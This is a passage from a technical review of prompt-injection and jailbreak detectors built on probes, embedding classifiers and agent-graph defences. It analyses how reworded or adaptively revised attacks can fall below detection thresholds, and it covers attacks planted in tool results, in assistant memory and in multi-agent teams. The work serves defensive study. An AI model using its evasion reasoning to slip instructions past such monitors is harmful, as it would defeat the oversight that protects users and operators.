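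| Delete the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The most informative failure is the removal of 16 directions that identify a dataset. Detection of attacks rose by 21 points in LLMail, a dataset of emails, but fell by 34 in InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool results. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the chosen directions did contain information the probe used. Apparently, they also carry information about whether a text is malicious. This is plausible because an instruction hidden in a tool result is both a kind of attack and a recognisable format. Any method that simply deletes the format therefore loses some of the evidence about the attack.

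Fomin did not tune these seven methods exhaustively, and the second classifier in particular gave unstable results between runs. Better versions might help more. But none of the methods adds new data. If every tool result in the training set is malicious, the probe cannot learn to recognize harmless ones, however the examples are weighted.

### Comparison with released detectors

A probe may still do better than the alternatives on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin compares it with Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 and LlamaGuard, and with Llama-3.1-8B as a judge. For each comparison, he set the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate on the harmless datasets matched the other detector's. Each cell shows the share of attacks caught by the other detector, then the share caught by the probe.

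| Kind of attack | Prompt-Guard 2, at 0.4% | LlamaGuard, at 3.0% | Llama as judge, at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7%, 45.8% | 97.4%, 63.9% | 85.8%, 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5%, 20.4% | 28.9%, 55.6% | 60.0%, 62.7% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3%, 20.5% | 27.4%, 60.4% | 7.1%, 64.9% |
| Password extraction | 100%, 11.5% | 15.2%, 54.1% | 31.8%, 63.4% |

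The probe beats LlamaGuard and the judge on everything except harmful requests, where LlamaGuard's training is most relevant. It beats Prompt-Guard 2 only on harmful requests and trails it on everything else. Fomin writes in his introduction that the probe beats all three on hidden instructions at equal false positive rates, but in his own figures it does not beat Prompt-Guard 2 there.

The strict setting matters most for busy agent traffic. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a post about the same work, describes the probe's false positive rate as still too high for use on its own and recommends using the probe as one stage of a larger system. The comparison may also understate the probe's relative performance, because the probe was never trained on the dataset under test, while the released detectors may have been trained on some of these public datasets.

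### Training on a single malicious dataset

The losses look far worse in *False Sense of Security*, where Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last-token hidden states of seven models, using one harmless and one malicious dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out texts from the same two datasets in every combination, but fell as low as zero on other datasets.

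Most of the new test sets contain only one class, so accuracy is the true positive rate on sets of harmful requests and 1 minus the false positive rate on sets of harmless texts. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the harmless training data.

| Malicious training data | Test texts | What accuracy measures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
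| BeaverTailsEval | Held-out texts from both training datasets | Correct decisions on both classes | 99.5% |
| BeaverTailsEval | Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 1 − false positive rate | 86.0% |
| BeaverTailsEval | HarmBench (harmful requests) | True positive rate | 29.0% |
| BeaverTailsEval | AdvBench (harmful requests) | True positive rate | 41.7% |
| AdvBench | Held-out texts from both training datasets | Correct decisions on both classes | 99.5% |
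| AdvBench | AdvBench with harmful content replaced | 1 − false positive rate | 20.6% |
| AdvBench | The same harmless texts, rephrased | 1 − false positive rate | 96.0% |

The 99.5% and 29.0% figures therefore measure different quantities. It is better to compare the 29% with the 14% of Dolly's harmless instructions that the same probe flagged. The probe flagged harmful requests about twice as often as harmless ones, which is poor but better than random flagging.

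To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that counts the words and short phrases in a text and multiplies together how typical each one is of malicious and of harmless texts. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%, so word and phrase counts are enough to classify such data accurately. The probes may still rely on something else, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy from different evidence.

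The replacement test is more direct. GPT-4o exchanged the harmful parts of each request for harmless ones and kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probe still called 79.4% of these texts malicious. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless texts without changing what they asked, and the false positive rate fell to 4%. Since the content was harmless both times, the phrasing must account for most of the difference. (Whether rewording a real attack hides it is a separate question, which this test does not answer.)

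The 79.4% may be less bad than it looks. The reported percentages fit a test on all 500 AdvBench prompts better than one on the 100 held out from training. If all 500 were used, most of the replaced texts were near-copies of prompts the probe had seen labeled "malicious", and a high false positive rate on them is less surprising. The recovery after rephrasing still shows how much the decision depended on form.

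Individual words also affect the score. XSTest is a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. A classifier could also wrongly flag a travel agent's message about a "last-minute killer deal" or a request to "override the old booking."

The choice of classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4b, logistic regression and a small neural network were also 99% accurate on familiar data and about 23% to 30% accurate on the replaced texts. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on new data, and so did probes on models without safety training.

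Yet when Wang and colleagues asked each model whether a prompt was harmful, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, without further training. The information was evidently available in the model, but the probe's training data did not require the probe to use it. Wang and colleagues did not report how the models answered on the replaced texts or on XSTest, so it is unclear whether asking directly would have avoided the probe's mistakes on them.

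### Shifted scores and lost rankings

Much of the gap between an AUC of 0.912 and a detection rate of 29% comes from the measure. Suppose a new source lowers the logits of all its messages by 3, malicious and harmless alike. The ranking within that source stays the same, but the classifier misses most attacks at the old threshold. A lower threshold would restore detection. A low true positive rate at a fixed threshold can therefore mean either that the scores have shifted or that the classifier no longer ranks malicious messages above harmless ones.

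The figures of Wang and colleagues cannot settle which of these happened. The probe trained on BeaverTailsEval has one known point on its curve of true and false positive rates, with 14% of Dolly and 29% of HarmBench flagged. The curve never falls, so it is at most 0.29 high to the left of that point and at least 0.29 high to the right. The AUC must therefore lie between

0.86 × 0.29 ≈ 0.25

and

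0.14 × 0.29 + 0.86 ≈ 0.90

The result fits a ranking worse than guessing, and it also fits one nearly as good as Fomin's pooled figure.

The rest of the difference comes from the training data. Both studies tested final-layer probes on Llama-3.1-8B with the same three datasets, so their decisions can be compared.

| Malicious training data | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged (false alarms) |
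|---|---|---|---|
| Many datasets, without the one under test | 42.8% | 90.8% | 0.4% |
| BeaverTailsEval only | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| ForbiddenQuestions only | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |

Training on many sources gave the best result in every column. It more than doubled detection on AdvBench and nearly eliminated false alarms on Dolly, but the probe still missed most of HarmBench. The classifiers and their thresholds differ a little between the studies, so small gaps in this table are not meaningful. The large gaps suggest that a varied training set removes much of the problem, though a substantial part remains.

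The thresholds in *When Benchmarks Lie* show that scores shift between sources. The threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. BIPIA's low threshold is weak evidence of a shift, because 95% of its texts are malicious and flagging nearly everything gives a high F1 score. Only 37% of Deepset's texts are malicious, so its low threshold is better evidence that the probe scored a new source too low.

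*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of four chat models, using 1,600 prompts from six datasets, and tested them on 12 families of jailbreak prompts. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, one of the training datasets, the probes flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead lowered the false positive rate to 3–5%, but it also reduced average detection from 77–95% to 40–71%, depending on the model.

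Changing the threshold is not always enough, as one family of jailbreaks shows. On Llama-3, the probe's AUC for this family was 0.59, only slightly better than chance. On Llama-2 it was 0.88, but at the 5% threshold the probe caught only 0.2% of the attacks. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few highest-scoring ones, so lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also have flagged many more harmless prompts.

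### From hidden states to agent messages

All of these probes take hidden states as input, while the classifier in this design usually takes the output of a sentence encoder. The closest evidence comes from Akinrele and Gowda's frozen-embedding classifier. Its AUC was 10 to 28 points lower on outside data than on familiar data. That drop is at least as large as most of those Fomin found, but Akinrele and Gowda's classifier had far less training data. The drop was largest on the set with attack-like harmless prompts, as one would expect if the classifier depends on trigger words.

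Sentence embeddings also contain information about which dataset a text came from. Fomin compared the average similarity of texts from the same dataset with that of texts from different datasets, and the difference was about 0.09 for both text embeddings and hidden states. None of these studies applied the retention measure or the replacement test to a sentence encoder, so the size of the problem there is uncertain, though there is little reason to expect it to be absent.

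The evidence is weaker for messages between agents. None of Fomin's 18 datasets contains such messages, and the nearest is InjecAgent, whose attacks are hidden in tool results. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of these attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Even the 98.9% is hard to interpret, because InjecAgent is entirely malicious and no other dataset in the collection consists of tool results, so a probe that flagged every tool result would score 100%. Agents read many harmless tool results, and the test doesn't measure how many of those the probe would flag.

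Operators who build their own training sets are likely to create the same problem. Real attacks on a given team of agents are rare, so the malicious examples will usually come from public benchmarks or from a language model told to write them, and the harmless ones from the team's logs. Before trusting a good result, an operator can compute the AUC of a rule that uses only each message's source, as with the 0.97 above. If the classifier's AUC is not clearly higher, the result is weak evidence that it detects attacks. The operator can also leave out one source at a time, where a source can be a deployment, an agent framework or the model that wrote the attacks. With stored embeddings and 769 parameters, refitting the head 17 times takes little compute.

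The more lasting remedy is to include both malicious and harmless messages from every source. The operator could take logged messages and change only what they ask for, as in the pair of hotel messages where "bank statements" replaces "name and arrival time". The booking reference then appears equally often in both classes and gets almost no weight. The success of Kale and Vishwanath's matched examples suggests that this can work within the applications the training data covers. If a language model writes all the malicious versions, though, the classifier will learn to detect that model's style, so the same model should also rewrite some of the harmless messages.

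## Why reworded attacks can be missed

In the test by Wang and colleagues, rephrasing harmless texts removed most of a probe's false alarms. If rephrasing also lowers the scores of malicious messages, attackers could use it to avoid detection. A classifier on sentence embeddings should resist this, because contrastive training gives texts of similar meaning similar embeddings, so a reworded attack should get almost the same score as the original. Keyword rules lack this protection because they match particular words. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, gives the usual view that classifiers handle paraphrased attacks better than rules do but also flag many legitimate questions about attacks.

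However, a linear head can give very different scores to two embeddings that lie close together.

### How far a rewording can move the score

If rewording moves a message's embedding from **e** to **e**′, its logit changes by

*z*′ − *z* = **w** · (**e**′ − **e**)

As for any two messages, this cannot exceed ‖**w**‖ times the distance between the embeddings. For embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of *c*, that gives

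|*z*′ − *z*| ≤ ‖**w**‖ · √(2(1 − *c*))

Suppose the weight vector has length 12 and an attack scores 0.95, which is a logit of 2.94. A rewording with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original can lower the logit by at most 3.8. A drop that large would bring the logit to −0.85 and the score to 0.30, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would deliver the message.

The logit drops by the full 3.8 only if the embedding moves in the direction exactly opposite to **w**. A shift of the same length in a random direction in the 768-dimensional embedding space typically changes the logit by only 3.8/√768, or about 0.14, which leaves the score between 0.94 and 0.96.

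| Cosine similarity to the original | Largest possible drop in the logit | Lowest possible score | Typical change in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 7.6 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The bound also gives a guarantee. A message with a positive logit keeps a score above 0.5 under any rewording whose cosine similarity to the original is higher than

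1 − *z*² / (2‖**w**‖²)

This figure is 0.97 for the example attack. An operator can compute it for every attack in a test set, but it doesn't cover rewordings whose embeddings are further from the original, and attackers can use those. Which rewordings count as far also depends on the encoder.

Scaling **w** and *b* down together does not help, because it leaves the boundary where it was. The quantity that matters is *z*/‖**w**‖, the distance from the embedding to the boundary.

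### Which rewordings lower it

Real rewordings fall between random changes and changes aimed perfectly at lowering the score. They alter tone, vocabulary or length, and each of these probably moves embeddings in a fairly consistent direction. The effect on the score depends on how much weight the linear classifier gives that direction.

Suppose that 10 of the example's 12 units of weight lie along a direction that reflects a commanding tone, and that turning an order into a polite request moves the embedding by 0.3 along it. The logit then drops by 3.0, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.49, just below the threshold. Reordering the clauses may move the embedding just as far but along directions with little weight, which hardly changes the score. The cosine similarity to the original is about 0.955 in both cases, so the operator cannot tell from similarity alone which rewording will bring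 the score below the threshold.

Rewording an attack can greatly lower its score if it removes the features the linear classifier relies on, which are likely to include trigger words and dataset shortcuts. Ordinary rewording may have little effect. An attacker can find effective rewordings without knowing the classifier's weights, because seeing which attempts succeed gives some of the same information.

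### Agents restate one another's messages

Agents also reword messages when nobody is trying to evade detection. The hotel agent summarises a listing for the planner, and the planner passes the gist to the payment agent. If the listing contains a planted instruction to book the most expensive suite, the hotel agent may report it as a recommendation. The listing reached the hotel agent as a tool result, so a classifier that scores only agent messages never receives the original text. But it will often have been trained on attacks in their original wording.

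*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures how often AI assistants reword malicious content stored in their memory when they write documents for other people. Affected assistants repeated the stored instruction word for word in 55% of new documents, reworded it in 13% and left it out of 32%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shares were 64%, 19% and 17%. The paper describes rewording as far more common than omission, but the overall figures do not support this. Rewording may be more common in ordinary messages between agents than in these documents, because an agent has less reason to keep the exact words in a message.

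Random shifts partly cancel over several restatements, so ten shifts of 0.14 typically add up to only about 0.44 (0.14 × √10). But if every restatement makes an instruction sound a little less like an order and lowers the logit by 0.5, the shifts add up in full, and an attack that started with a score of 0.95 scores below 0.5 after six restatements. An operator who scores every message can still catch an earlier version, but one who scores only the messages to the payment agent can check only the last.

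### Detectors tested on reworded attacks

None of the tests below used a linear classifier on a sentence embedding, so they are indirect evidence about this design. In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite openly harmful prompts into subtler ones that still produced harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, then compared six detectors. The table's last column shows how the same detectors did on an ordinary dataset of jailbreak prompts.

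| Detector | Type | AUC, reworded prompts | AUC, ordinary jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | Judge | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| UniGuardian | Effect of masking words | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | Guard model | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | Guard model | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.1-8B | Guard model | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | How unexpected the words are | 0.47 | 0.19 |

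Rewording does not explain the two Llama Guard models' results in the third column, because both were already close to guessing on the ordinary jailbreaks. Granite Guardian and UniGuardian did much worse on the reworded prompts, and the judge did about equally well on both kinds of prompt. The two columns use different prompts, so only large gaps between them mean much. Some figures may also reflect performance at a fixed threshold rather than how well the detector ranks texts. Lin and colleagues point out that if a detector outputs only yes or no, its AUC is the average of the true positive rate and the share of harmless texts it passes.

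UniGuardian masks random groups of words in a prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If a few words control the answer, masking them causes an unusually large change. A thorough rewrite can spread the attack over the whole text, so no small group of words stands out. This may explain UniGuardian's drop, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that large rewrites weaken the signal. They attribute the judge's better result to the rewritten prompts still mentioning dangerous subjects. An encoder would probably also detect such subjects, but a request for bank statements contains nothing so conspicuous, however it is phrased.

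*Reflex-Guard* (2026) is closer to the linear classifier, since it applies boosted decision trees to dense embeddings. It gave 60 harmful prompts with an altered structure an average score of 0.05. It flagged none of them at its default threshold of 0.25 and all at 0.03. The lower threshold is only useful if few harmless prompts score above 0.03.

The same rewording also affects some detectors much more than others. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) reports a test in which a model rewrote 40% or 60% of each prompt in another style. On one of the three datasets, three of the five detectors failed to detect the harmful prompts. The paper's own detector did best on all three datasets. Smaller models may be more sensitive to rewording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models gave different safety scores to paraphrases of the same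 text, and that the scores varied more for small models. The paper's self-supervised training method made the scores more consistent and improved calibration.

### When rewording weakens the attack

A reworded attack has to get past the detector and still work on the receiver. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *GuardrailAgent*. Their system first compares a prompt's embedding with those of known jailbreaks. If none is similar enough, a language model checks the prompt against descriptions of known attack strategies. The researchers used a second model to reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts step by step, aiming to get them past the similarity filter.

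| | Passed the similarity filter | Passed both checks | Produced a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | 16.1% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Original prompts | Not reported | 6.9% | 4.9% |

Only about a fifth of the reworded prompts that passed the filter also passed the second check. Rewording lowered the overall success rate from 4.9% to 1.4%. Chang and colleagues suggest that it removed some of the structure that made the prompts effective.

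This is good evidence for using two checks that rely on different features, but it does not show that attackers gain nothing from rewording. The rewording targeted only the similarity filter, so the test does not include an attacker who adapts to both checks. An attacker could also send the original whenever it works better, and would then succeed at least 4.9% of the time. The target was also ChatGLM3-6B, an old model that needs elaborate jailbreaks to misbehave, whereas a plain request to a trusting agent has no elaborate structure for rewording to break. In *GitInject* (2026), a study of injected instructions in automated software pipelines, paraphrasing each tested text ten ways never changed whether it worked.

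In Chang and colleagues' tests without this extra rewording, the system caught every prompt that used one of several fixed templates. Two other methods write and refine each prompt individually, which produces more varied texts, and the system caught 76% to 78% of their attacks on ChatGLM3-6B. A classifier trained on many copies of a few templates could do very well in a test and still miss attacks with more varied wording.

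### Reworded instructions and false beliefs

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also tests a classifier that screens what assistants store in memory. The classifier uses Jev, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. The question is whether a list of memories contains signs of prompt injection, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Content of the memory list | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Original malicious instructions | 104 of 104 |
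| Malicious instructions reworded by a language model | 12 of 12 |
| Malicious instructions in twelve different styles | 11 of 12 |
| False beliefs without instructions | 1 of 5 |
| Ordinary facts about the user | 0 of 104 |
| Legitimate rules, reminders and formatting preferences | 24 of 24 |

Rewording barely affected the scores, which were at least 0.98 for the originals and between 0.96 and 0.99 for the reworded versions. Presenting an instruction in a different style lowered the scores more, to between 0.31 and 0.94. The sample is small, and twelve detections out of twelve are still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 22%. The reworded versions avoided the original vocabulary but were not revised in response to the classifier's scores, so these results are weak evidence about an attacker who keeps revising a message to lower its score.

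The last row suggests why rewording had so little effect. Jev gave high scores to almost anything that told an assistant what to do, including the user's own rules. A reworded attack still gives instructions, so it keeps the feature that triggered the flag. When the question was instead whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user, Jev flagged only 4 of the 24 legitimate entries and still caught all the original attacks and 11 of the 12 styles.

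A false belief does not give an instruction, and four of the five false beliefs scored below 0.10. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore supports only the narrow claim that a classifier can detect reworded instructions if it responds to the act of giving an instruction rather than to particular phrases.

### Training on reworded attacks

The most direct remedy is to include reworded attacks in the training data. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tests this on the tool results that agents receive. Its detector, CAD, scores each sentence separately and deletes those it classifies as malicious.

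CAD uses a frozen encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, and represents each sentence by two embeddings. The first is the embedding of the sentence alone. The second measures what the sentence adds to its surroundings. If *q* is the user's request, *s* the whole text and *s*₋ⱼ the text without sentence *j*, it is

φ(*q*, *s*) − φ(*q*, *s*₋ⱼ)

where φ is the encoder. Together the two contain 2,048 numbers. A small neural network with two hidden layers, about 558,000 parameters in all, turns them into a probability. A text of *n* sentences needs 2*n* + 1 runs of the encoder, or 21 for ten sentences. Even so, agents with CAD took between 0.91 and 1.05 times as long on average as agents without it.

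A language model wrote the training data, using examples from three AgentDojo applications (banking, Slack and travel). This produced 24,665 labelled sentences. Liu and colleagues then continued the training with altered attacks, using the combined loss

*L* = α · *L*(altered) + (1 − α) · *L*(original)

A larger α gives more weight to the altered attacks. They compared two ways of producing them:

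- For paraphrases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three new versions of each malicious passage in each of seven styles. The new version replaced the original in the same document, and the encoder computed new embeddings. The paraphrases did not respond to the detector's scores.
- For perturbed features, nobody writes any text. The method changes the numbers in a malicious sentence's embeddings in the direction that most increases the loss. Each number can change by up to 25% of the average size of the numbers in its half of the vector. The result may not be the embedding of any real sentence.

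The main tests used agents based on GPT-4o-mini. The static tests used attacks with fixed wording. In the adaptive tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each attack over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt to improve the next. AgentDyn, a second benchmark, has longer tasks and applications that did not appear in CAD's training data. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, then the share of attacks that succeeded. All results are from before any training on altered attacks.

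| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 40.0% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 4.2% | 17.8% |
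| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

Without a defence (first row), the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the static ones, so rewording made them somewhat weaker. But against PIGuard on AgentDojo, the success rate rose from zero for static attacks to 26.7% for adaptive ones, about half the adaptive attacks' rate without a defence. An operator who had tested PIGuard only on the standard wording would have believed it stopped every attack.

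CAD also did worse against adaptive attacks, though by a much smaller margin. At thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75, the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo stayed between 7.3% and 8.0%. The sentences CAD missed must mostly have scored far below the threshold, so catching them required retraining.

### What the extra robustness costs

The next table shows the effect of training on altered attacks.

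| α and type of alteration | AgentDojo: tasks completed | Adaptive attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no altered attacks) | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.005, paraphrases | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.005, perturbed features | 57.7% | 6.6% | 26.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.01, paraphrases | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.01, perturbed features | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
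| 0.05, paraphrases | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.05, perturbed features | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |

On AgentDojo, an α of 0.01 roughly halved the success rate of adaptive attacks and lowered the share of tasks the agent completed by about 7 to 8 percentage points. With paraphrases and an α of 0.05, no adaptive attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. Liu and colleagues describe this loss as modest, though it is more than a quarter of the tasks the agent had been completing.

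The trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks was much worse on AgentDyn. At an α of 0.05, few attacks succeeded, but the agent could hardly do any work because CAD deleted so much of what it needed. The smaller losses on AgentDyn are harder to interpret. Without altered attacks, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks at a threshold of 0.5 but only 23.3% at 0.75, where CAD should delete less. All the per-application results in that comparison are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 tasks per application. With so few tasks, the 36.7% may be a lucky result, and the drop from there to about 26% may overstate the real loss.

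The results also varied widely between applications. With perturbed features and an α of 0.01, the success of adaptive attacks in the Slack application fell from 14.3% to 6.3%, while the share of tasks completed under attack stayed near 48%. In the travel application, attack success fell only from 4.3% to 3.3%, and the share of tasks completed without an attack dropped from 50% to 27%. A travel team like the one in the running example would have lost many completed tasks for little added protection. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each deployment, which requires test tasks that resemble the real ones.

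The most surprising result is that perturbed features did almost as well as real paraphrases, although they may not match any text. They also need no language model to write variants, and an operator who has stored only embeddings can still use them. Paraphrases did better when attack success on AgentDojo had to reach zero. At higher values of α, however, they reduced task completion more. At α = 0.1, the agent completed 24.6% of AgentDojo tasks with paraphrases and 44.0% with perturbed features.

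### Applying the remedies to a linear head

Liu and colleagues trained a neural network, so their figures may not carry over to a head with 769 parameters. Both methods work on a linear head without modification, and the worst perturbation even has an exact formula. If each number in the embedding can change by at most ε, the logit of a malicious message can fall by at most

ε · (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₇₆₈|)

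The loss on that message becomes ln(1 + exp(−*z*(worst))), where *z*(worst) is the logit after this drop. Training then favours weights that keep malicious messages above the boundary even after the drop. For the weight vector of length 12, assume that the weights and the numbers in the embedding both follow a normal distribution around zero. If ε is 25% of the average size of the numbers in the embedding, the logit drops by about 1.9, although the embedding moves by only 0.2.

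Training on perturbed features treats every direction in the embedding as equally open to attack. Paraphrases are more specific because they show which directions change when the meaning stays the same. In the earlier example, training on paraphrases that vary in tone would lower the tone weight. If it fell from 10 to 3, turning an order into a polite request would lower the logit by 0.9 instead of 3.0. The head would also become worse at detecting attacks whose tone was the main evidence against them. Because the head is linear, it has few ways to compensate unless the embedding also reflects intent in some other direction.

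CAD paraphrases only the malicious sentences for training, so the detector may have learned the paraphrasing model's style. That might explain part of the worse results at high α, though Liu and colleagues do not test it. The paraphrasing model can also be attacked. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), malicious text manipulated the model that wrote the variants, and the classifier trained on its output then flagged more harmless messages.

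Before choosing a remedy, an operator can measure the problem by rewording each of a set of labelled attacks several times and recording how much the logit changes from the original to each rewording. If the changes average about zero with a small spread, that kind of rewording is harmless. A clearly negative average means that the classifier relies on wording, and an average of −3 would be enough to hide an attack that scored 0.95. All versions of an attack should be kept together in either the training data or the test data, or the measured shift will be too small. The rewordings should include restatements by the team's own agents, since the classifier will receive these most often.

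## Adding the sender, the conversation and the network

Some attacks contain no message that is malicious by itself, so training on reworded text does not help against them. *GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak that starts with an agent locating a confidential report and ends with it sending the contents to an outsider. The sequence is harmful even though each operation looks ordinary.

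A classifier that scores one message also lacks the sender's identity. The simplest remedy is one extra weight per agent:

*z* = **w** · **e** + *u*(sender) + *b*

Adding *u* isn't enough, because it shifts the scores of all a sender's messages equally. Suppose that, as before, only the payment agent should receive the traveller's billing address, and that only the flight agent needs her passport number. Flagging the flight agent's request for the address but not the payment agent's identical one requires *u*(flight) to be higher than *u*(payment). Flagging the payment agent's request for the passport number but not the flight agent's requires it to be lower, so no choice of weights does both. A separate linear head for each of the four agents would solve this with 3,076 parameters, but each head would need its own labelled attacks. Where the operator already knows which agent may receive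 which data, a fixed rule takes less work and needs no training.

Earlier messages are harder to include because embedding the whole conversation as one text would dilute a short harmful passage, as happens in long messages. The methods below instead keep a separate embedding for each agent or step and represent the connections between them as a graph.

### How G-Safeguard works

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores agents instead of single messages. It runs after each round of a conversation. A sentence encoder embeds what each agent has written so far, and this embedding becomes the agent's node in the message graph. A learned function computes an embedding for each edge from all the messages one agent has sent to the other.

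A graph neural network then passes information along the edges. One round of the update is

**h**ᵢ(new) = COMB( **h**ᵢ, AGGR{ ψ(**h**ⱼ, **e**ⱼᵢ) : *j* sends to *i* } )

Here **h**ᵢ is the current vector of agent *i*, and **e**ⱼᵢ is the embedding of the edge from *j* to *i*. The function ψ combines a sender's vector with the edge embedding, AGGR merges the results from all senders into one vector, and COMB merges that vector with the agent's own. After two update rounds, an agent's vector also reflects agents two steps away.

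A scoring function and a sigmoid turn the final vector into the probability that the agent is under attack. The system then cuts the outgoing connections of every flagged agent, which can still receive messages in the next round. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as logistic regression, with labels for agents instead of messages.

A simple version of the update shows what mixing does to the scores. Suppose the new vector is halfway between the agent's own vector and the average of its senders' vectors. With a linear head, the logits mix in the same way:

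*z*ᵢ(new) = ½ *z*ᵢ + ½ · (average of *z*ⱼ over all senders *j*)

Suppose an attacker controls the planner, whose messages have a logit of 3. The payment agent is honest, has a logit of −1 and receives messages only from the planner, so its new logit is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1, a score of 0.73. The planner receives messages from three other honest agents with an average logit of −3, so its logit drops to 0, a score of 0.50. The payment agent now scores higher than the planner. A trained network can avoid this mistake by weighting its inputs differently, but it still has to learn to distinguish an agent that spreads a claim from one that only received it.

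### What G-Safeguard achieved

Wang and colleagues tested teams of agents built on five language models in four layouts (chain, tree, star and random). Some agents were attackers that argued for wrong answers, carried out malicious instructions from tools, or relied on false records planted in their memory. The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers at the start and after three rounds of discussion.

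| Team | Attack | Start | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, star | Wrong answers to common-sense questions | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain | Wrong answers to common-sense questions | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, star | Tools | 2.7% | 40.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, star | Planted memories | 8.5% | 50.6% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, star | Tools | 6.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |

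In the first three rows, the defence kept the share close to its starting value. Cutting connections can usually do no better, because it stops a false claim from spreading but does not correct the agents that already hold it.

The failure in the last row occurred in all four layouts. On tool attacks against teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, the share was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the defence than without it. Wang and colleagues trained the detector only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and conclude that it generalises to other models. The results for wrong answers and planted memories mostly support this, but the Claude results on tool attacks do not. The defence may have raised the share by cutting off honest agents whose messages would have corrected the others.

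The detector also worked on larger teams. Wang and colleagues trained it on teams of eight agents, then used it on teams of 20 to 80 without retraining. In a team of 65, it cut the share of agents compromised after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%.

G-Safeguard cannot replace a classifier that scores messages before delivery, because it analyses a round only after the round has ended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time it identifies an attacker. In the travel team, a single delivered request could lead the planner to send the bank statements.

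### BlindGuard: training without labelled attacks

G-Safeguard needs conversations with labelled attackers. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BlindGuard* that real attacks are too rare and too well disguised to provide such labels, and that a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss others. Their system, like XG-Guard, trains only on ordinary conversations.

BlindGuard describes each agent by three vectors: the embedding of its own response, a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings, and the average over the whole team. A small neural network combines them into one vector **z**ᵢ. To simulate attacks, the training procedure picks some agents at random and adds noise to their embeddings:

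**x**(altered) = **x** + α · ‖**x**‖ · **ε**/‖**ε**‖

The vector **ε** points in a random direction, and α sets the size of the change. At α = 0.5, the altered embedding typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 to the original. Contrastive training then moves the vectors of unaltered agents closer together and those of altered agents away from them.

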